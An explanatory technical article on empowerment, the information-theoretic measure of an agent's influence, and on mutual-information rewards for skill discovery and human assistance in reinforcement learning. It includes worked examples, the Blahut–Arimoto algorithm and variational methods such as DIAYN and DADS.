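# Empowerment and mutual information as objectives for agents that interact with people

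## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. The agent may be a robot, a program in a simulated world, an animal or a person. The measure treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the signal sent and what the agent then senses as the signal received. As elsewhere in information theory, the unit is the bit. An agent with zero bits of empowerment cannot make any difference that it could sense. An agent with one bit can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, and each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes it can choose from.

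Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They wanted a drive that could guide an artificial creature in place of a task-specific goal. They focused on the agent's own empowerment, meaning its own influence, and later researchers applied the same mathematics to human empowerment. An artificial assistant, such as a robot or program that helps a person, can be rewarded for keeping that person's influence high, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Researchers disagree about whether such objectives keep an agent responsive to people or push it to seek control. Some of the disagreement is about substance, and some arises because several different quantities are called empowerment.

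### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of this research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$, which includes everything about the situation that affects what follows. The agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The world is deterministic if each action in a given state has only one possible result, and noisy if an action can have several. An agent with limited senses receives only an observation, which gives it partial information about the state.

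An agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$. The agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and it learns by adjusting its policy to increase their total. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A designer normally chooses the reward to fit a task, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot.

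An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own interaction with its surroundings, not from an assigned task. Curiosity is a familiar example, where a program can earn reward for finding things it cannot yet predict. Empowerment is also an intrinsic reward, but it favours different behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey *Empowerment – An Introduction* that an agent that has found a highly empowered state has no reason to leave it, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

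### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Three quantities from information theory make up the definition. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x),$$

the average uncertainty, in bits, about the value of $X$ before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a fair choice among eight options has 3. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known.

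Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing the other. It is 1 bit if $Y$ is a faithful copy of a fair coin toss $X$, and 0 if the two are independent. It is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. For example, a barometer carries information about tomorrow's rain but has no influence on it. To use mutual information as a measure of influence, one has to set $X$ from outside, as an experimenter would, and see how $Y$ responds. Salge and colleagues build this requirement into their account of empowerment, following Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

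Channel capacity adds a maximisation. A channel is a table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ for what comes out when $x$ goes in, and its capacity is

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y),$$

the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Mutual information depends both on the channel and on how often the sender uses each input. Capacity depends on the channel alone. A telephone line has the same capacity whether its owner talks all day or never picks it up.

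### The definition of 2005

Klyubin and colleagues started from a puzzle in biology. Evolution gives feedback largely through death, which is sparse for a population of modest size. Animals would do better with a local signal of which situations are good, and many seem to have one. For a bacterium it might be the surrounding sugar concentration, for a chimpanzee its social status, and for a person the money in a bank account. Each signal is useless to the other two creatures, but sugar, status and money all bring more options. The researchers also note that strategy in the board game Othello improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, as a rough guide to who is winning.

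*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces the idea behind empowerment to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who resolved always to act so as to increase the number of choices. It also cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. As a claim about evolution, the idea remains a hypothesis. Salge and colleagues, who support it, say the evidence they survey is not conclusive.

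Counting available actions would be the obvious way to measure options, and it goes wrong in two ways. Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity handles both. For an agent in state $s$, let $A^n$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and let $S_{t+n}$ be the reading of the agent's sensors when the sequence has run. The $n$-step empowerment of the state is

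$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s),$$

which is to say the largest number of bits that $n$ actions can put into what the agent senses afterwards. The number $n$ is the horizon.

An agent that uses empowerment as a reward computes the empowerment of each state that its next action could lead to, then takes the action that leads to the highest score. The distribution $p(a^n)$ that achieves the maximum is part of calculating that score, and the agent doesn't follow it. The distribution typically spreads actions over many different outcomes, so an agent that followed it would look restless or random. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) separates the action that the agent takes from the "probing" sequences inside the calculation, which the agent never carries out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic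 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximising policy "a device for scoring the state". The 2005 paper did interpret the distribution as the actions that an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensors, but that is a different aim from reaching a state where it could do so.

### A corridor with five cells

As an example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor gives its position. The horizon is two steps, so there are nine possible action sequences.

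In a deterministic world, the actions fix the final state, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. From cell 3, in the centre, the agent can reach all five cells, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. From cell 1 it can reach only cells 1, 2 and 3, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. From cell 2 it can reach four cells, which gives 2 bits.

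The input distribution matters even here. If the agent at the centre picked among its nine sequences with equal probability, it would return to cell 3 a third of the time, because three sequences lead there (left then right, right then left, and staying twice), while only one leads to each end. The mutual information would then be 2.20 bits. Reaching 2.32 bits requires weighting the sequences so that the agent ends up in each cell with probability one fifth.

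An agent that starts in cell 1 and is rewarded for its empowerment walks to cell 3 and stays there permanently, doing nothing, because its empowerment is highest there.

Noise lowers empowerment without removing any option. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one for a red lamp and one for a green lamp, and the wiring swaps them 10% of the time. If the agent uses the buttons equally often, each lamp is equally likely to light, so $H(S) = 1$ bit. The uncertainty left after a given button press is the entropy of a 90:10 coin, 0.47 bits. The capacity is therefore $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, compared with 1 bit for perfect wiring. The number of reachable outcomes is two in both cases, since either button can still light either lamp when the wiring is noisy. At a 50% swap rate, there would still be two reachable outcomes, but empowerment would be zero.

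### Choices that change the number

Calculating an agent's empowerment requires first specifying several things that the general definition leaves open, including the horizon and the sensors.

With a horizon of one step, only adjacent walls affect empowerment, so an agent in a tiny room scores the same as one in an open field if neither is next to a wall. Longer horizons give higher scores to places from which the agent can reach more of its surroundings. In a map of a 10-by-10 maze reproduced by Salge and colleagues, empowerment at horizon 5 ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). Past a certain horizon length, the differences disappear again. In the corridor, an agent can get from any cell to any other in four steps, so every cell scores 2.32 bits and an agent seeking higher empowerment has no reason to prefer one cell over another. Salge and colleagues call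 this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful, all-knowing agents find no structure in the world to guide them.

The choice of sensors decides which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The outcomes are the same if the sensors register only the visible page, but different if they also register the feeling of the hands. In their grid-world experiment, which the survey also describes, a box sits in the middle of an open floor. When the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment is the same at every position, as if the box were not there. When the agent can also sense the box, empowerment rises close to it, because ending up in the same place with the box moved is now a separate outcome. If the box is immovable, empowerment falls near it whether or not the agent senses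 it, because the box is only an obstacle. The sensors can also belong to another agent, as in transfer empowerment, which is the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's observations.

Empowerment can be calculated open-loop or closed-loop. The 2005 definition is open-loop, so it considers only fixed sequences of actions, chosen at the start and run to the end whatever happens. In a closed-loop version, each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far. Without noise, this makes no difference to the information that reaches the final state, because the agent can predict everything it would observe. Tiomkin and colleagues show the effect of noise in a grid world called the Windy Bridge. A narrow bridge, three steps long, runs between two stretches of deadly water and leads from a cramped area to a wide open one. At each step, with some probability, a gust moves the agent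 to a random neighbouring cell. Most fixed sequences end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves to increase it stays on the cramped side. Closed-loop empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, because an agent that can correct for the wind will usually get across. The gap between the two values widens as the wind grows stronger.

Feedback brings a technical complication. If a person opens an umbrella whenever it rains, then umbrellas carry information about rain, and plain mutual information between the person's actions and observations would count this as influence over the weather. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes it. For actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and observations $O_1, \dots, O_n$, with each action coming just before the observation of the same number, it is

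$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

At each step, the sum adds the information that the actions so far provide about the new observation, beyond what earlier observations already provided. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) restate a conservation law for directed information, under which the total mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations back to later actions. They follow Capdepuy, who defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information from actions to observations.

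Directed information also counts the whole trajectory as the output, whereas the 2005 definition counts only the final sensor reading. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form and note that it can never be smaller than the other two. This is because the policies in the maximisation include open-loop scripts, and the trajectory includes the final state. The effect is large in the corridor, where all nine sequences from the centre trace different paths, even the three that end where they began. The centre therefore scores $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. The table gives each cell's value in bits under five versions of the measure.

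| Version | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cell, horizon 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Final cell, horizon 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Final cell, horizon 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Whole path, horizon 2 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| Final cell and a record of both actions, horizon 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

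In the last row, the agent's sensors include a memory of its own actions. That memory alone distinguishes every script from every other, so the score doesn't depend on the corridor.

The measure that Tiomkin and colleagues computed on the Windy Bridge, process empowerment, differs from directed information, although both allow feedback. It is the maximum mutual information between the final observation and the whole history of actions and intermediate observations. Because that history includes the intermediate observations, chance events along the way count as influence. A leaf that drifts at random to one bank of a stream and sticks there controls nothing, but its position halfway predicts its final position, so its process empowerment would be positive. The researchers acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise, and say that a purer version would drop the intermediate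 observations. They kept these observations because an extension of the standard algorithm for capacity can compute the resulting formula.

### Capacity and effective empowerment

All the versions so far are capacities: they concern what an agent could do. Much recent research uses a different quantity, the mutual information between actions and future states under the behaviour that the agent actually follows, with no maximisation over behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call it effective empowerment. For a person H with policy $\pi_H$ and a robot R with policy $\pi_R$, they define it as

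$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with near moments more likely than distant ones. The discount factor $\gamma$ thus replaces a fixed horizon. They drop the maximum because an assistant can watch what a person does but has no samples of what the person would do under every other policy.

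Other names are in use for the same division. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, speak of potential and effective empowerment and credit the distinction to Capdepuy, who called the second kind "actualized". *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "on-policy empowerment" for the one-step case. Whatever the name, the effective quantity can never exceed the capacity of the same channel, because the agent's actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximisation. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the top, from which many routes lead down. An agent that maximises effective empowerment sets off down the routes, a different one for each of its skills. (In their definition the input to the channel is a skill, a whole way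 of behaving, in place of a single action.)

Effective empowerment can be zero even where capacity is at its highest. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so $I(A; S^+) \le H(A)$. If an actor is fully predictable, the entropy of their next action is zero, and so is their effective empowerment. For example, a person at the centre of the corridor who always walks right has a capacity of 2.32 bits at horizon 2, the highest in the corridor, but an effective empowerment of 0. A weaker habit lowers effective empowerment less. Someone who presses the red button 90% of the time, on the lamps with the faulty wiring, has an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits and a capacity of 0.53.

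This is awkward for a measure of how much power a person has, because people who know what they want tend to be predictable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse someone who pursues each possible goal by a deterministic policy. Once the goal is known, the person's actions generate no directed information. An observer who does not know the goal can learn from the actions, but only which goal it is. If a person at the centre of the corridor is equally likely to head for the left end or the right end, their first step gives this observer one bit of information, but gives none to a friend who already knows where they are going. To generate as much information as possible, the person would have to act randomly, which someone who pursues goals competently avoids.

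*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the entropy bound to argue that when the next stretch of a text is predictable, an assistant may as well write it, because writing it themselves would give the person little influence. Here, a low score identifies chores that the person can hand over, and does not measure how powerful the person is.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. When outcomes are noisy, computing it requires finding the probability distribution over action sequences that maximises the mutual information between those sequences and their outcomes. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs a finite list of action sequences $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the probability $p(s \mid a_v)$ of each outcome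 under each sequence, starting from the current state.

1. Give every sequence the same probability, $p_v = 1/m$. Other starting values will do, provided that none is zero, since the algorithm can never revive a sequence with probability zero.
2. For each sequence, compute how distinctive its outcomes are against the average over all sequences:
$$d_v = \sum_s p(s \mid a_v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a_v)}{\sum_i p(s \mid a_i)\,p_i}.$$
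3. Multiply each probability $p_v$ by $2^{d_v}$, and divide all the results by their sum so that they again add up to one. Distinctive sequences gain weight and redundant ones lose it.
4. Recompute the $d_v$ with the new probabilities. The current estimate of empowerment is their weighted average, $\sum_v p_v d_v$. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For example, if the agent starts at the centre of the corridor, each of the nine sequences initially has probability 1/9. Only "left, left" reaches cell 1, so that outcome has probability 1/9 and the sequence has $d = \log_2 9 = 3.17$. The two sequences that end in cell 2 have $d = \log_2 4.5 = 2.17$, and the three that return to the centre have $d = \log_2 3 = 1.58$. The right-hand side mirrors the left. The weighted average is 2.20 bits, the value for random scripts. Step 3 then multiplies the weights by 9, 4.5 and 3. Dividing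 by the sum gives "left, left" a probability of 1/5, the two sequences that lead to cell 2 1/10 each, and the three that return to the centre 1/15 each. Every cell now has probability 1/5, all the $d_v$ equal $\log_2 5$, and the estimate is 2.32 bits. One round is enough here, but noisy worlds usually take many more.

The true capacity always lies between the weighted average of the $d_v$ and the largest $d_v$, so the gap between these two bounds can be used to check progress. In the example, the bounds start at 2.20 and 3.17 and meet after one round. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a gap of this kind to certify the capacities in their simulations to within a hundred-millionth of a nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

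### When exact calculation fails

The algorithm handles each action sequence separately, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With the maze's five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five and about 95 trillion of length twenty. Closed-loop versions require even more computation, since they need an action for every history the agent might encounter. The method also requires known transition probabilities, which are available for a grid world but hardly ever for a kitchen with a person in it. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) judged that the difficulty of calculating mutual information between two interlinked processes had so far limited empowerment maximisation to simple cases.

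Pruning makes somewhat longer horizons practical to compute. Salge and colleagues describe a technique that keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends each by a few steps, and prunes again. The result approximates the capacity.

In a continuous world, empowerment can be infinite. A motor voltage, for example, is a real number with infinitely many digits, so an agent with perfectly precise sensors in a world without noise could encode unlimited information in a single action. Getting a finite value requires an assumption about noise, and the value depends on that assumption. Dividing the continuum into bins also gives finite values, but it can create differences where none exist. Suppose that an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. In one step, the agent can reach two bins from 1.5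 but only one from 1.0. It therefore appears more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) avoids the bins by sampling. Its method takes a representative list of action sequences and draws random outcomes for each from a model of the world. It then replaces the sum in step 2 with an average over the samples. The model must also give the probability that each of the other sequences would have produced each sampled outcome, which the method calculates by assuming Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The remaining steps are unchanged. Good estimates need many sequences and samples, and Salge and colleagues report that the published applications all had to run offline because they were too slow for a robot to compute as it moves.

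A faster approximation treats the world around the current state as linear. The sensor reading is $S = TA + Z$, where the matrix $T$ says how strongly each component of the action moves each sensor and $Z$ is Gaussian noise. The actions need a limit on their average squared size, $P$ (engineers call it power), since otherwise the agent could drown out any noise by acting more violently. A standard decomposition of $T$ splits the problem into independent directions, each with its own gain $\sigma_i$. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the capacity is

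$$C = \max_{P_1, P_2, \dots}\ \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P.$$

The best division of the power is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Directions with high gain are the deep parts, so they fill first. With gains of 2 and 1 and a power budget of $P = 0.5$, all the power goes to the stronger direction. With $P = 3$, the stronger direction gets 1.875 and the weaker gets 1.125, for a capacity of 2.09 bits.

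The linear approximation is quick to compute, and researchers still use it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) linearises the dynamics at each step and uses iterative water-filling to calculate the empowerment of several agents that share a world. But the approximation holds only for actions small enough to have roughly proportional effects, and the local slope may not reflect a cliff edge one pace ahead. The method limits the squared size of actions largely because this makes the mathematics tractable, and Salge and colleagues concede that other limits would suit real motors better.

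None of these methods scales to camera images or text. For those, researchers train neural networks to estimate a bound on mutual information from the agent's own experience. Nearly all the methods that scale this way estimate effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous worlds.

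## How do agents learn from mutual-information rewards?

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward for each step, but mutual information depends on everything the agent might have done and everything that might have followed. To provide a per-step reward, researchers train a second neural network, the decoder, alongside the agent. The decoder takes an outcome and estimates what the agent did to bring it about. The agent receives more reward when its behaviour makes this estimate easier.

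### From a bound to a reward

In most of these methods, the agent learns a set of skills. A skill is a policy with an extra input $z$, which the training program draws at random from a distribution $p(z)$ and then holds fixed for a while. The same network might come to walk left when $z = 1$ and right when $z = 2$, although nobody specifies in advance what each value should do. If $S$ is a state that the agent reaches while using skill $Z$, then

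$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(z \mid s)].$$

The first term is easy to calculate, since the designer usually chooses $p(z)$. The second contains $p(z \mid s)$, the probability that the agent is using skill $z$ given that it has reached state $s$. Calculating this probability exactly would require knowing how often each skill leads to $s$.

David Barber and Felix Agakov showed in 2003 that an estimate will do. Let $q(z \mid s)$ be the decoder's estimate. In any state,

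$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid s)}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log q(z \mid s)\big] \ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Replacing $p(z \mid s)$ with $q(z \mid s)$ can therefore only lower the total, which gives the Barber–Agakov bound:

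$$I(Z;S) \ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid s)].$$

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence, so it shrinks as the decoder improves. Since $H(Z) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]$, the right-hand side is also the average, over the agent's own experience, of

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

The agent can compute this number for each state it visits and treat it as an ordinary reward.

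Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so that $\log_2 p(z) = -2$. If the decoder gives a probability of 0.9 to the skill in use, the reward is $\log_2 0.9 + 2 = 1.85$ bits. If all four skills lead to the same places, the decoder can do no better than give each a probability of 0.25, and the reward is 0. If the decoder is confidently wrong and gives the skill in use a probability of only 0.01, the reward is $-4.64$ bits.

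These rewards are for single states, and the bound applies to their average. Suppose the decoder always gives one skill a probability of 0.9, divides the rest evenly among the others, and is right 90% of the time. The average reward is then 1.37 bits, which is the true mutual information if the decoder's probabilities are correct in every state. If the decoder instead gives the same skill 0.99, the average falls to 1.16 bits, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A low reward can mean that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor.

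Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a skill $z$ from $p(z)$.
2. Let the agent act with that skill and record the states it reaches.
3. Adjust the decoder so that it gives $z$ a higher probability in those states.
4. Compute the rewards, adjust the policy to earn more of them, and start again.

One can also write mutual information as $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$ and train a network to predict states from skills, but this is usually harder. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that predicting the skill from the state is a simple classification or regression problem, whereas predicting a camera image requires modelling the probabilities of all possible images. Some assistance methods use a third approach, contrastive estimation, which trains a network to tell real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones.

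### Actions and future states

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bound to the original form of empowerment, which uses action sequences instead of skills. Their decoder predicts the actions from the starting and final states. It also conditions each prediction on the previous action, because actions may have an effect only in combination. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent makes two binary choices, and the result is whether they differed. If the agent makes each choice at random, neither choice alone carries any information about the result, but the two together carry one bit, which a reward that scored each action separately would not include.

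Mohamed and Rezende also train the distribution over action sequences, so their method approximates capacity and not just the information in the agent's current behaviour. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of any state, and the agent takes the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment, as in the 2005 proposal.

Mohamed and Rezende tested their approximation of empowerment in grid worlds with at most 400 states, which are small enough for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute exact values. The horizon was five steps, and the network took 20-by-20-pixel images as input. The exact and approximate maps peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, they report a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an $R^2$ of 0.90. A greedy agent only compares states, so an estimate that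 ranks them correctly is good enough even if its values are somewhat off.

The same method ran in worlds too large for exact calculation. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent walled off the entrance to a corridor and survived behind the wall. In a simple physics simulation, it learned to escape from a predator. Its reward had no term for lava or predators, but either would have reset the agent and so reduced its influence over where it ended up.

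### Options and final states

Fixed action sequences work poorly in noisy environments, as the Windy Bridge example showed. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) replaced them with options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. Because an option is a policy, it can respond to events along the way. The agent's reward increases with how well the decoder can infer the option from the state where it ended.

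One experiment measured the benefit of feedback in a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, where the environment pushed agents in random directions as they moved. An agent that could respond to the pushes achieved empowerment equivalent to choosing among about 46 states, compared with about 5 for an agent that received only the starting and final states.

Another of their experiments tested whether the method could ignore things outside the agent's control. The agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could change which digits appeared, but the environment chose the handwriting at random from a collection of 60,000 images. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but only 100 pairs of digits for the agent to choose between. Its learned empowerment was 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 states, so the random handwriting did not inflate the estimate.

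These results came from the second of two algorithms that Gregor and colleagues describe. The first gives the policy a separate input for the option. It learned 30 distinct destinations in a small grid but failed with neural networks, apparently because the reward kept shifting as the decoder learned. They got it to work only by holding the reward fixed for periods while the policy caught up. The second algorithm has no such input. It treats each action as a choice, and its decoder infers those choices from the final observation. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased in noisy environments and leads to suboptimal solutions, so 46 states may not be the most an agent could have achieved in the noisy grid.

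### Skills and states along the way

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extended skill discovery to simulated robots with many joints. Its method, DIAYN, applies the decoder to every state the agent visits, so the agent gets feedback throughout an attempt. DIAYN also keeps all skills equally likely, whereas Variational Intrinsic Control can learn the skill probabilities $p(z)$. Learning them makes successful skills more frequent, so those skills get more practice while the others stop improving. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran both methods on the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, Variational Intrinsic Control soon sampled only a handful of its skills.

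DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Its full objective is

$$H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z),$$

where the last term is the randomness of the actions within a skill. Two skills that stay close together will stray into each other's territory if both act randomly, and the decoder will then confuse them. The agent can avoid this by moving the skills apart.

Leaving $\log p(z)$ out of the reward can change what the agent learns, even when the skills are equally likely and the term is constant. In the four-skill example, omitting it would turn a reward of 1.85 bits into a penalty of 0.15 bits at every step. An agent that could end the episode would then do best to end it immediately.

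Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The Ant, a simulated robot with four legs, learned to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the best skill for each of three standard locomotion tasks and trained it further with that task's reward. Networks that began with a skill learned faster than networks trained from scratch. This comparison does not count the earlier skill training, which is reasonable if an agent will reuse its skills for many tasks, but less so if it will do only one.

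### Skills and next states

A skill that a decoder can recognise may still be hard to use. If "skill 7" sometimes ends a metre to the north and sometimes three metres to the north-east, a planner can't rely on it. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, addressed this by training a network to predict the next state from the current state and the skill. The reward in their method, DADS, is

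$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)},$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are randomly drawn skills. It is high when the network predicts the step well from the actual skill and poorly from the others. If the actual skill makes the observed step ten times as probable as the average skill does, the reward is 3.32 bits. The denominator is itself an estimate, so the average reward only approximates the mutual information and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

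The predictive network also serves as a model for planning. Given a task, a planner simulates several sequences of skills, picks the best, carries out its first skill for a few steps, and plans again. The agent doesn't need any further training for this.

Sharma and colleagues tested DADS by sending the Ant to target positions. A controller that learned to choose among DIAYN skills could not steer it to the targets, but the same kind of controller succeeded with DADS skills, which varied much less from one run to the next. In another test, the Ant received a reward only when it came close to the target. An agent trained directly on randomly chosen targets failed to navigate under this reward. For targets up to about 20 metres away, planning with DADS skills worked about as well under this reward as it did with continuous feedback on distance.

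Human guidance partly shaped the skills in these navigation tests. For both DIAYN and DADS, the researchers counted only the Ant's horizontal position as the outcome when computing the reward, so skills that differed only in how the legs moved earned nothing extra. As with the choice of sensors, the designers assigned no task, but they chose to reward the differences that a navigation task needs.

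### Goals as skills

Many robots learn by goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the training program sets a target state and rewards the agent for reaching it. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a form of variational empowerment, meaning empowerment estimated with a bound like Barber and Agakov's.

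The connection is easiest to see if the skill $z$ is a target position $g$ and the decoder is a fixed formula. Suppose the formula guesses that the target was wherever the agent ended up, with a bell-curve error of width $\sigma$. Then

$$\log q(g \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert s - g \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

using natural logarithms. Apart from the constant, the reward is now a penalty on the squared distance from the target, which is a common reward for goal-reaching. The difference from DIAYN is that its decoder learns what each value of $z$ means as training proceeds, whereas here the formula has settled the meanings in advance.

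### What the reward leaves out

The decoder can only recognise skills in places it has seen. When the agent enters a new area, the decoder may assign the wrong skill or fall back on equal probabilities. In the four-skill example, an agent that leaves a familiar spot worth 1.85 bits for a new one could receive a reward of 0 or less, even if the new area offers many more outcomes. The agent would gain from exploring only after the decoder had learned the new area. Gregor and colleagues noticed this problem in their first algorithm, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes it as actively discouraging exploration.

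In familiar states, the agent faces a different problem, because the reward has a ceiling. With four equally likely skills, the reward can't exceed 2 bits, and the agent reaches this limit as soon as the decoder is certain which skill is being used. In the five-cell corridor, if one skill ends in cell 2 and another in cell 3, the decoder can tell them apart perfectly from the final cell, so sending them to cells 1 and 5 would not increase the reward. Similarly, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, in a simple grid world, DIAYN without its randomness bonus is at an optimum when its skills divide the cells evenly between them, so traveling farther would bring no additional reward.

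*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the agent starts at the centre of a disc. It can assign each skill a slice of the disc and take one short step into that slice, so the decoder identifies every skill even though the agent stays near the centre. DIAYN's bonus for random actions encourages the agent to move outward, because near the centre those actions can easily take it into the wrong slice. But this incentive weakens once the skills are far enough apart that such errors are rare, which may happen well before the agent reaches the edge.

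A 2019 experiment is consistent with this concern. The method in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* trains an agent to attempt the most distant goals it can reach. In simulated locomotion, the learned skills moved the agent farther than DIAYN's did, and still in a variety of directions. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours its method, because the score was distance travelled.

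In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) replaced the mutual-information objective, arguing that it doesn't match the kind of spread that makes behaviour useful. Their alternative accounts for the distance between states, so two skills that end far apart can earn more than two that are merely distinguishable. However, *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) argues that mutual-information skill learning can largely account for METRA's benefits. If so, the earlier methods' problems may come less from mutual information itself than from how they represented states and estimated the bound on it.

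Better estimation would not remove every limit. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that skills learned by maximising mutual information do not include an optimal skill for every possible reward. A small example shows how a useful behaviour can drop out. Suppose a robot has three routines, each of which lights one of three lamps:

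| Routine | Red lamp | Green lamp | Blue lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The mutual information between routine and lamp peaks at 0.9 bits when the robot uses A and B equally often and never uses C. Including C would make the lamps less informative about the routine. If a later task rewards the blue lamp, C is the best routine, but the robot has not learned it.

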